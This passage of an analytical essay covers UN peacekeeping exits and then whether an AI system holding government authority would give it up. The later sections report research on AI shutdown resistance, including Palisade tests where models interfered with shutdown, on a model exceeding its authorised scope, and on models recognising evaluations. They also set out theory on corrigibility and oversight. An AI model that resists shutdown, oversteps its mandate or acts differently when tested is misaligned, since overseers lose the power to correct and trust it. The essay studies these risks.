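Withdrawal seems to make relapse less likely if the Council mostly leaves secure countries, but it seems to add 38 percentage points to the risk if missions are mostly forced out of fragile ones, even though its true effect is between 5 and 20 points. Matching similar countries helps, but only for recorded differences, and diplomats may know things that no dataset will include, such as a general's plan for a coup.

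The number of cases is also small. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri counted 56 completed UN peacekeeping missions, or 48 excluding those from before the 1990s, and many of these had no role in state-building. So few cases can show that a sharp decline after withdrawal is not inevitable, but the Council can't use them to predict what will happen in the next country.

### Liberia and Guinea-Bissau

The evaluation OIOS published in June 2026 looks at individual cases more closely. It covered Liberia, Guinea-Bissau, Somalia and the Congolese province of South Kivu, but followed only the first two after the UN mission left. The evaluators conducted 53 interviews, reviewed 354 UN documents and 141 from other sources, and surveyed 32 planners and heads of local UN offices, 27 of whom replied.

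Early planning, which they found inconsistent in general, was inadequate in both Liberia and Guinea-Bissau, but the results there were very different.

UN observers left Liberia in 1997, after the warlord Charles Taylor won an election, and war resumed within two years. A much larger UN mission arrived in 2003 and closed in March 2018. Liberia has had no large-scale conflict since the closure, and in 2023 the sitting president lost a close election and accepted the result. Liberia's World Bank governance scores fell in the first year after the mission closed and then stabilised.

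Guinea-Bissau, a small West African state with a long history of coups, declined seriously after its UN political mission closed at the end of 2020, but it did not relapse into civil war. It suffered reported coup attempts in 2022 and 2023, and its president dissolved parliament in both years. The army took power in 2025. The country's governance scores fell between 2020 and 2024, and drug traffickers continued to threaten the state.

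Planning does not explain the difference well. Liberia's mission finished its strategy very late, whereas Guinea-Bissau's studied the causes of conflict in detail, and a UN official there told the evaluators that the "analysis still holds". With UN support, Guinea-Bissau also adopted its first national anti-corruption strategy and its first human rights action plan, which a benchmark could have counted as progress.

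The closure does not explain the coups well either, because soldiers had seized power in 2012 while the UN mission was in the country. Liberia had a tired population, a disbanded rebel movement and no army strong enough to rule. Those conditions probably mattered more than either transition plan.

The UN did keep more political staff in Liberia. A unit of 19 people, some of them based outside the capital, advised the senior UN official who remained and helped regional organisations to calm political disputes. The UN dismantled the unit when outside funding ran out, and its contacts and information were then largely limited to the capital. In Guinea-Bissau, the UN gave the mediation work to its regional office for West Africa, with an extra $1.7 million. That office covers 14 countries, and several people told the evaluators that its envoys visited too rarely to keep up with events.

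This comparison is suggestive, but two countries are too few to be conclusive, and the evaluation has other limits. Forty-one of the 53 interviews were with people inside the UN. In some cases the evaluators could not collect evidence on the ground, so they used governments' statements in UN meetings in place of outside views. Records were also poor, and in one of the two countries, UN leaders who arrived later called the transition a "black hole".

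### East Timor, 1999 to 2012

East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed much of the territory. An Australian-led force restored order. The UN then governed until 20 May 2002, when it handed power to an elected government.

A support mission replaced the UN administration, starting with up to 5,000 troops and 1,250 police. By May 2004, when it returned responsibility for policing to the Timorese, it was shrinking to fewer than 500 troops. Early in 2005 Annan recommended keeping a small peacekeeping mission for another year, but the United States and Australia thought the country no longer needed one. The last peacekeepers left in May 2005, and a political office remained.

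The crisis began inside the institutions that the UN had helped to build. In early 2006 soldiers from the west of Timor-Leste complained that officers from the east were discriminating against them. The army dismissed nearly 600 of them in March, more than a third of its strength. A protest in Dili, the capital, turned violent in late April. By the end of May the army and the police were fighting each other, and soldiers had shot dead eight unarmed police officers who were leaving their headquarters under UN escort.

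At least 37 people died and about 150,000 fled their homes, roughly 15 per cent of the population. Australian troops began to arrive a day after the government asked for help. The prime minister resigned in June. In August the Council created a new mission with up to 1,608 police, who again took over much of the policing.

That mission stayed for more than six years. In February 2008 rebel soldiers shot and nearly killed the president, José Ramos-Horta. But the police gradually took back their duties, and the 2012 elections were peaceful. The mission closed at the end of that year, and there has been no comparable crisis since.

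The extra year that Annan wanted would have ended on 20 May 2006, in the middle of the crisis. A few hundred peacekeepers might have kept the army and police apart in April, or they might have been preparing to leave. The UN's more serious mistake was to treat the security forces as ready once they had been trained and equipped, without settling what the army was for or addressing why its members distrusted each other. The crisis emptied much of the capital, but it killed too few people to count as a relapse in a dataset that requires 1,000 deaths.

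### Darfur after 2020

The joint UN and African Union force in Darfur had more than 20,000 soldiers and police at its peak. As it shrank, about two million people were still unable to go home. Day reports that a 2019 assessment proposed treating the benchmarks as long-term indicators instead of conditions for leaving. Sudan's new government asked for at least another year, which delayed the closure. The mandate ended on 31 December 2020.

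Just over two weeks later, fighting in and around El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, killed more than 100 people. The government had promised a protection force of its own but had barely begun to deploy it. Looters later stripped several of the bases the UN had handed over for civilian use.

The peacekeepers had already left El Geneina in 2019, and an attack on displaced people there that December killed dozens. The withdrawal may well have contributed to both that attack and the later one, but the evidence for this is the absence of troops from the city rather than the date the mandate expired.

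The larger relapse came in April 2023, when Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) went to war. That year the RSF and its allies killed thousands of people in El Geneina, many of them Masalit. In October 2025 the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, and carried out mass killings there.

Peacekeepers in Darfur could not have prevented a war that began as a struggle for power in Khartoum. They might have sheltered some civilians, although Sudan's authorities had obstructed them for years. The International Peace Institute's *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025) cites a study of African missions from 2000 to 2011, which found that peacekeepers were effective in protecting civilians from rebels. But in Darfur, much of the danger had come from the state and the militias it armed.

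The Council had planned the withdrawal assuming that the government would protect people, although government security forces had long been among their main attackers. A police training target could not have dealt with that problem. According to Day, UN officials and diplomats also knew that some essential work would stop when the mission's budget of more than $700 million ended.

### When to leave and what to leave behind

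These cases give little support for requiring missions to stay a minimum number of years. Guinea-Bissau had some form of UN mission for two decades, and Cil and colleagues found that the economic benefit of having peacekeepers nearby began to reverse after about five years. The ability of local forces and politicians to manage without a mission is a better guide to when it should leave than the length of its stay.

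An election is a poor time for peacekeepers to leave, even though it gives the UN a success to point to. *(UN-)Protected Elections* (2023) points out that violence is likely around elections. According to Forti and Connolly, the Security Council increased political tension in Liberia by setting a closing date for the mission without seriously considering how close it was to the 2017 election. A newly elected government may also reject a plan that its predecessor agreed to. Waiting until several months after a new government takes office, as the UN did in East Timor in 2012, avoids some of these problems and gives the UN time to see whether the losers have accepted defeat.

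Withdrawing in stages, as the UN did in Sierra Leone, is worth the extra cost where the host allows it. The mission in Liberia reduced its troops over ten years and handed over responsibility for security two years before it closed. A similar overlap would have helped in East Timor, where the peacekeepers left a year after the police took over, before the police had faced a serious political crisis.

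A mission also takes a lot of equipment and services with it. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Protection after UN peacekeeping mission departures* lists airstrips, medical facilities, flights and the reports from which outsiders learn that civilians are under attack among the losses. Human rights monitors and political staff are among the cheapest of these to keep. In Liberia they should have had secure funding for at least five years, the period most estimates of relapse into conflict cover. The UN's Peacebuilding Fund gave $28.2 million to the UN's work in Liberia between 2021 and 2025, but a separate trust fund for the transition started late and donors only partly funded it.

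Meiske and Ruggeri stress that each closure needs its own plan, but they think a well-planned transition tends to go better if the UN or a regional organisation follows it with another arrangement. Between 1947 and 2018, 42 per cent of closed UN peacekeeping missions were followed by another operation, run by the UN or someone else. They do not test whether those countries did better, and such a test would face the same selection problem. East Timor had a UN political office in 2006, and Sudan had a new political mission when Darfur's peacekeepers left, but neither could stop armed violence.

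A small office can send a warning, but someone else has to respond. Britain had promised troops to Sierra Leone, and Australian soldiers reached East Timor within a day of its request, but no government stood ready to send troops back to Darfur in 2020. Before the last battalion leaves a country where relapse is a real danger, the Council should find out which government would send troops back, how quickly, and whether the host would let them in.

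## Whether an AI system would give up governing authority

Peacekeepers go home when their mandate ends, partly because their own governments command and pay them. A government that gave an AI system power over public decisions would need other grounds for expecting to get that power back. The system might act to keep its authority, or officials might come to depend on it too heavily to manage without it.

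### From advice to decision

Delegated authority is decision-making power that one body has given to another and can in principle take back. Software can hold very different amounts of it.

| What the system does | Example | What officials need in order to stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | answers questions about permits | another source of information |
| Recommends | ranks bids for an official to approve | staff who can rank bids themselves |
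| Decides, subject to appeal | calculates a tax bill | staff who can recalculate thousands of bills |
| Decides alone | sets a budget that nobody can reverse in time | people able to take over the whole task |

Governments have delegated narrow decisions to automated systems for years. Since 2017, German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions where a statute permits them and leaves officials no discretion. In Australia, the Robodebt welfare scheme used a simple averaging formula, with little human checking, to raise about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The formula could not have stopped anyone from ending the scheme, which ran until 2019 because ministers and senior officials wanted the savings and persisted despite warnings that it was unlawful.

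No government has publicly given an AI system power over national policy of the last kind listed in the table. Albania has come closest to claiming that it has.

### Albania's "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that the state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

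Diella never became a minister in law. DW reported that the president left it out of the 16-member cabinet he approved and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament still asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned it.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It added that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, so officials remain responsible for whatever they do with such a tool. The court did not examine the merits because it held that the decrees were not general rules and that the members lacked standing.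 Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who answers politically and legally for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

According to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may hold office and on conflicts between offices do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. That follows logically, but it leaves a gap if the system later influences ministers' decisions. However, Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reported that the court said public bodies using AI must guarantee human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. It is uncertain how far these remarks bind the government, since they appear in a ruling that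 dismissed the case.

On 17 November, after the ruling, the public broadcaster still called Diella a minister in its report on a new model of centralised procurement (Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama said at the presentation that the government was ready to start building the electronic system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. In its summary, the agency promises that humans will still make the decisions, but Rama said Diella would supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Both statements can be true if Diella only flags problems, but officials who have to justify every departure from its advice may soon follow it every time.

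For now, Diella does little that would need supervision. Pérez found its role in tenders still unclear after a year, and an expert quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) considered it a standard online service with a human face. By Rama's own figures, the share of procurement procedures held without competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, so Albania made most of that improvement before Diella existed.

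The people around the system also matter more than its title, because whoever sets the criteria can still decide who wins a tender, even if the evaluator is incorruptible. IntelliNews reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of the journalistic investigation into the agency, notes that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders and that no court has convicted anyone.

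Albania is a poor test of whether an AI system would give up authority, because its AI system, Diella, has none. Rama could withdraw Diella tomorrow and few decisions would change.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let itself be corrected, limited or shut down by those entitled to do so. The standard treatment of the idea is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. It says that a corrigible system should accept correction, avoid deceiving its operators, repair its safety measures or report when they break, and make sure that any new system it builds is also corrigible.

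An AI system may well resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose a health ministry gives a system the goal of making hospital waiting lists as short as possible by December. If the system predicts that the lists will be longer if officials switch it off in March, it will tend to choose plans in which it keeps running, unless something else in its design counts against them. Almost any long-term goal gives the same result.

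Soares and his colleagues examined compensating the system for shutdown. If continuing is worth 8 to it and shutdown is worth nothing, the designers add 8 to the value of shutdown, so the system no longer gains by preventing it. A generous severance payment might do the same for UN staff whose jobs end with their mission. But a system that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to keep its shutdown switch working. If the designers set the compensation too high, the system has a reason to provoke a shutdown. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

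The theory describes an idealised agent that ranks every outcome and picks the best plan. Critics doubt that present AI systems are much like that, because developers train language models first to predict text and then to follow instructions, and the models' apparent goals can change with the wording of a request. These doubts are a good reason not to read the theory as a forecast about any particular product, but they are less reassuring about a system that a government has set to pursue a target for years.

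### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, the system tries to give people what they want but remains unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. A human who stops the action gives the system useful information about what people want.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the public with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows the actual value, but the system has only these probabilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar setup, in which chance fixes the action's value before anyone moves.

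Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system defers to a human who never errs, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now let the human make the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 2, only while the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. The system should wait for the answer if the human errs 20% of the time, because deferring is then worth 4, but act alone if the human errs half the time, because deferring is then worth 1.

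The result changes quickly as the system becomes surer of itself.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | below 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | below 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | below 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a system benefits from deferring to a human only if the human errs less often than the system expects to err itself. A system that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer, and expects to lose by deferring to one who sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a system that has to estimate human preferences from what people tell it. If the human is not fully rational, the system will leave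 its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, because even an uncertain system gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs half the time.

Certainty is dangerous mainly because it can be mistaken. Suppose a system is 99% confident about actions that are good only 60% of the time. It will overrule a human who errs 10% of the time, because it calculates an expected payoff of 9.8 from acting alone and 8.9 from deferring. The actual average payoffs are 2 from acting alone and 5 from deferring.

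The more harm a bad action could do, the stronger the case for deference. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a system that is 95% confident should still defer to a human who errs up to about a third of the time. In public decisions, the possible harm is often much larger than the possible benefit. Wrongly cancelling a pension, for example, can do far more harm than paying one promptly does good. But the system has to give that harm the same weight the public would, and its designers may get the weight wrong.

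The game also assumes that the system is trying to serve the person with the switch. If it has some other goal, that person's judgement has no value to it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) shows that even a system built this way can lose its reason to obey if its programmers make a mistake in its starting assumptions. The 2025 analysis also leaves repeated exchanges to future work, though government consists largely of them. A system that learns from each exchange will become more confident and, by the table above, will have less and less reason to ask.

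### A system that does not care when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to avoid relying on the system's doubts. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) he proved that agents meeting some fairly innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The problem is worse with patient agents, which care more about the distant future and will give up more to still be operating then.

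He proposes giving up one of those conditions, the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent should have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

An AI system might improve a public service by 3 units if it ran for one year and by 20 if it ran for five. An ordinary agent prefers five years and would give up something to get them. Thornley's agent has no preference between the two. If blocking a shutdown took effort that would otherwise have produced 1 unit of improvement, the agent would achieve 2 units in a one-year run or 19 in a five-year run. Because it prefers 3 to 2 and 20 to 19, it has no reason to block the shutdown, and it does useful work for as long as it runs.

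This is the most promising of the theoretical answers because it does not depend on the overseer being wise or the system being humble. Its weakness is practical. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and his colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a simple grid. They reduced the rewards when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length, and the agents learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins efficiently. This does not show that a large model managing a ministry would behave the same way. Sceptics also doubt that such unusual preferences would survive further training that rewards a system for finishing long tasks.

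### What tests have found

Since 2025 researchers have tested directly whether language models accept a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems and warned them that they might be shut down before finishing. Their paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it. In the most extreme case this happened in 97 per cent of runs.

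Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by having orders both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reported that the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first. The Palisade researchers had also found that the wording mattered a great deal, but some of their results fit this explanation badly. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority.

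Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is probably right for much of the behaviour, so it seems premature to talk of a will to survive. The explanation is less reassuring for government, where orders conflict all the time. For example, a minister may tell a system to stop while a statute requires it to pay pensions on the first of the month.

A more general weakness of tests is that models may behave differently when they recognise one. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that the best model they studied could usually tell test transcripts from real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, compared with 0.92 for people. A good result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test, although recognising it doesn't show that the model behaved well for that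 reason.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI systems would resist a real shutdown, and that a test catches 90% of these resisters and passes all the other systems. Only about 2% of the systems that pass would then be resisters. If three-quarters of the resisters recognise the test and behave well, that share rises to 16%, little better than the 20% before testing. The Council has the same difficulty with a town that is quiet while a UN battalion is there, because the quiet may not last once the battalion leaves.

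In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Giving up a major release is expensive, so the company presumably took the result seriously. The decision also shows that a developer could still hold a model back.

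A model that exceeds its scope is not necessarily trying to gain or keep power. It may have misread an instruction or taken a task too far. For a government, though, staying within scope may matter more than accepting shutdown, because officials rarely order a shutdown but rely on the limits every day. A system that is told to check bids and also rewrites the specifications has expanded its own mandate without approval, whereas the Security Council has to vote for a UN mission's new tasks.

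### Losing the ability to govern without it

A government can lose the power to end an AI system even if the system never resists. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over those roles one at a time, each step may be sensible and popular, but institutions will have less and less reason to respond to the public. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated firms might become as unresponsive to its citizens as some oil-rich governments are to theirs.

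An institution can lose the option of switching off an AI system through staff departures alone. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 assessors who could do the work by hand and needs at least 600 to run without its AI system. If 10% leave each year and the office hires no replacements, 656 remain after four years and 590 after five. During the fifth year, the office becomes unable to run without the system, even though the off switch still works and nobody has decided to give it up.

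Even people who stay can lose their skills. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, doctors found a growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If officials lose skill in the same way, their error rate in the off-switch game rises while the system's confidence grows, and even a system designed to defer to them may have good reason to stop deferring.

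Politicians can also lose the will to govern. A minister could leave unpopular decisions to an algorithm, as Bosnian politicians left theirs to the High Representative, and the algorithm would never object.

Critics' most important reply to Kulveit and his colleagues is that AI systems that really do what people ask would help people notice the problem and fix it. A government could order its system to train human assessors or to explain each decision to parliament. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that competition discourages this, since a state that keeps slower human procedures may fall behind one that does not. This argument is more persuasive for armies and export industries than for tax offices, which have no foreign rivals.

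Critics also point out that losing a skill is often harmless. Few people, for example, want officials who can conduct a census with pen and paper. These critics argue that the public needs to be able to direct the AI system and replace it, neither of which requires being able to do the work by hand. This is largely right, but replacement requires a rival supplier, records that the rival can read, and officials who know enough to tell whether the new system is better.

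Finally, citizens who no longer work for the state may still vote, sue and own property, and governments have kept paying pensions to people who do no work. However, pensioners have always lived alongside workers and soldiers whom the state needed. No country has yet tested whether voting rights alone would be enough, and because the decline would be so slow, there is no obvious date by which either side would have to admit it was wrong.

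## Exit conditions that could bind an AI system in government

A slow loss of control has no natural deadline, but a legislature can set one in the law that gives an AI system its authority. The legislature could try to bind the system itself, the company or state agency that runs it, and the politicians who would have to take the authority back, though the law can bind some of them much more effectively than others.

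### Whom a legal text can reach

A law can require the people who build and run an AI system to design it in a certain way, but it cannot bind the system itself as it binds a person. The system has no property for a court to seize, and Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a platform without legal personality. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, especially those used in government, should be designed to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Passing a law that requires this design does not show that a particular system will refuse.

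Some limits, such as an expiry time, are easier to build. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and then expires automatically. This is a close technical equivalent of a lapsing mandate, but the expiry stops only transactions with people and computers that check the credential.

Exit conditions are easier to enforce against a company, because a government can fine it, sue it or stop paying it, as long as the company has money or staff within the courts' jurisdiction. A small country that rents its system from a powerful foreign firm may find this difficult. If a state agency runs the system, an exit condition holds only while judges are willing to rule against the government and the government obeys their rulings.

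The law can require politicians to vote on taking authority back from an AI system, but it can't make them vote yes. It can also set what happens if they do nothing, and that default mattered a great deal in Kosovo and Bosnia.

| Party | What a legal text can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | require its builders to limit what it can do | make it comply |
| The company or state agency | impose penalties and a duty to hand over records | reach money abroad, or a government that ignores its courts |
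| The politicians | force a vote and set the result of inaction | make them choose withdrawal |

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law to address a related problem, the use of AI to govern AI. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original goals, so administrative law has rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep the agency to those goals. The comparison is useful, but a court order to an agency works because the agency's staff obey courts. A government that has replaced those staff with software needs another way to carry out the order.

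### A pledge its author could change

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has shown how a self-imposed condition can fail. Its pledge concerned AI development rather than authority over a territory, but the company wrote the condition, judged its own compliance, and could rewrite the condition.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if its models reached a new level of capability before the safeguards were ready.

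Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
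- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

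The company still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and regular risk reports.

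The old pledge was less firm than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also report the company's argument that the pledge gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. A UN mission faces similar pressure when a frank report could get it expelled.

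In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on but was right to admit it openly. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, which makes the case more instructive. A condition is most likely to be burdensome when it applies, and an author who can change it will usually have a respectable argument for doing so. Under the policy, the chief executive and a responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. No outside party has to agree. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February, some of which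 moved control slightly away from management. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic can still hold back when it wants to. On 30 November it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay applied to training, whereas CyberScoop (2026) described it in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as a delay to the public release, with limits on employees' use. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

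*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. The law would also include outside testing and evaluators based inside companies. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, Nolan reported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A government that delegates authority to an AI system can avoid part of this problem by giving someone other than the operator the power to change the exit terms.

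### Authority that ends unless someone renews it

Researchers have begun to publish designs, many of them for commerce, that let a person revoke authority delegated to an AI agent. Applying those designs to government and adding terms from the record of peace operations is inference.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) says that when people let an AI agent use their online accounts, the permission should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and the user should know how long access lasts. If the user could not effectively revoke access, the arrangement would begin to resemble a transfer of the account. Similarly, a government that could not take back control of its customs service from an AI system would have given the service away.

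A mandate that lapses unless renewed avoids the problem in Kosovo and Bosnia, where the outside authority stays if nobody can agree to end it. But legislatures may renew the mandate out of habit, as the Security Council did for decades in Western Sahara, and then end a useful system over an unrelated quarrel.

A legislature could reduce both dangers by requiring a two-thirds vote for every renewal after the second and adding a fixed wind-down period after a failed vote. Habit alone would then not be enough to renew the system. The higher threshold would let a minority end a system that most people want, but the wind-down would give the majority time to win over some of that minority.

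### Judging the system without relying on it

UNMIK and the governments supervising Bosnia's High Representative helped to judge when their own authority should end. An AI system's operator should not help to judge when the system's authority should end, and an independent judge is not enough if the system produces the figures used to decide. For example, a customs system that decides which containers to search also determines how much smuggling appears in the records, so an auditor who works only from those records depends on the system as much as its operator does.

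The auditor could instead open containers at random. If 8 per cent of containers carry undeclared goods, an estimate from a random sample of 400 will usually be within about 2.7 percentage points of that rate. The audit office, rather than the system, would have to draw the sample.

Human auditors can check what is in a container without following an AI system's reasoning, even if the system knows far more than they do. Budgets are harder to check, because the effects of moving money from roads to clinics may take years to appear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that reviewers also need enough knowledge and time, and the actual power to say no. An audit office with six staff and a two-week deadline would fall well short of that.

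The benchmarks should measure both how well the system governs and how well people can govern without it. Good results with the system running do not show that officials could manage alone, just as good results from Afghan units that relied on American support did not show that those units could operate alone. A suitable measure might be how many tax returns officials can assess correctly in a week with the software off.

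This benchmark can backfire, because if the system stays until people are ready to replace it, an operator can keep the contract longer by letting those people's skills decline. The law should therefore reduce the system's powers and the operator's fee when the result is poor. Unlike the two governments in Abyei, a company that earns money from a system clearly wants to keep it in place.

Officials can show that they can govern without the AI system only by doing so from time to time. In Sierra Leone, the UN tested the police by handing regions over to them one at a time. Aviation has a similar problem. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of automation could weaken their skills.

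Services would get worse during human-run periods. If officials ran a service for one month in every 24 and did it 20% less well, the public would lose about 0.8% of the service's value over the two years. That loss is modest in a tax office but might be unacceptable in an ambulance control room, where the system could keep running in the background and warn of dangerous mistakes. Staff may also prepare for a planned test, so some periods should begin without notice and cover one office at a time.

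### Taking the authority back in practice

A government that wants to take authority back from an AI system needs control over the system's computers, money and access to public databases.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "legal kill switch". Its triggers include the expiry of an agreement, an instruction from the person responsible for the agent, and copying without registration. Revoking an agent's credential also cancels every credential that depends on it, including those of other AI agents working under that agent. But revocation does not affect a copy made outside the agreed terms, because that copy has no credential to cancel, so the proposal relies on everyone covered by the scheme refusing to deal with it.

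That protection fails wherever no person or computer checks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. For example, a treasury could require a human signature on large payments and keep the only administrator accounts for its databases. The government would also need the legal right and the practical means to cut off the servers, which is difficult if they are in another country.

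A switch could also be abused, for example by a minister who wants to stop a system that has just found fraud in his department. Suppose the treasury, a court and the legislature each hold a key, and any two can shut the system down. If each has a 5% chance of using its key wrongly in a given dispute and a 10% chance of failing to use it when it should, independently of the others, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 0.7% and of a failure to act about 2.8%. Both figures are lower than with a single keyholder. They would be higher if one party controlled all three institutions.

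Exit also requires a successor that can take over. Croatia was ready to govern Eastern Slavonia, but Gaza's exit terms have no comparably certain successor. A standby administration to replace an AI system would need trained staff, current records they can read, and legal power to act from the first day. These staff could carry out the random inspections and run the service during the human-run periods, which would address the main objection, the cost of paying people to wait.

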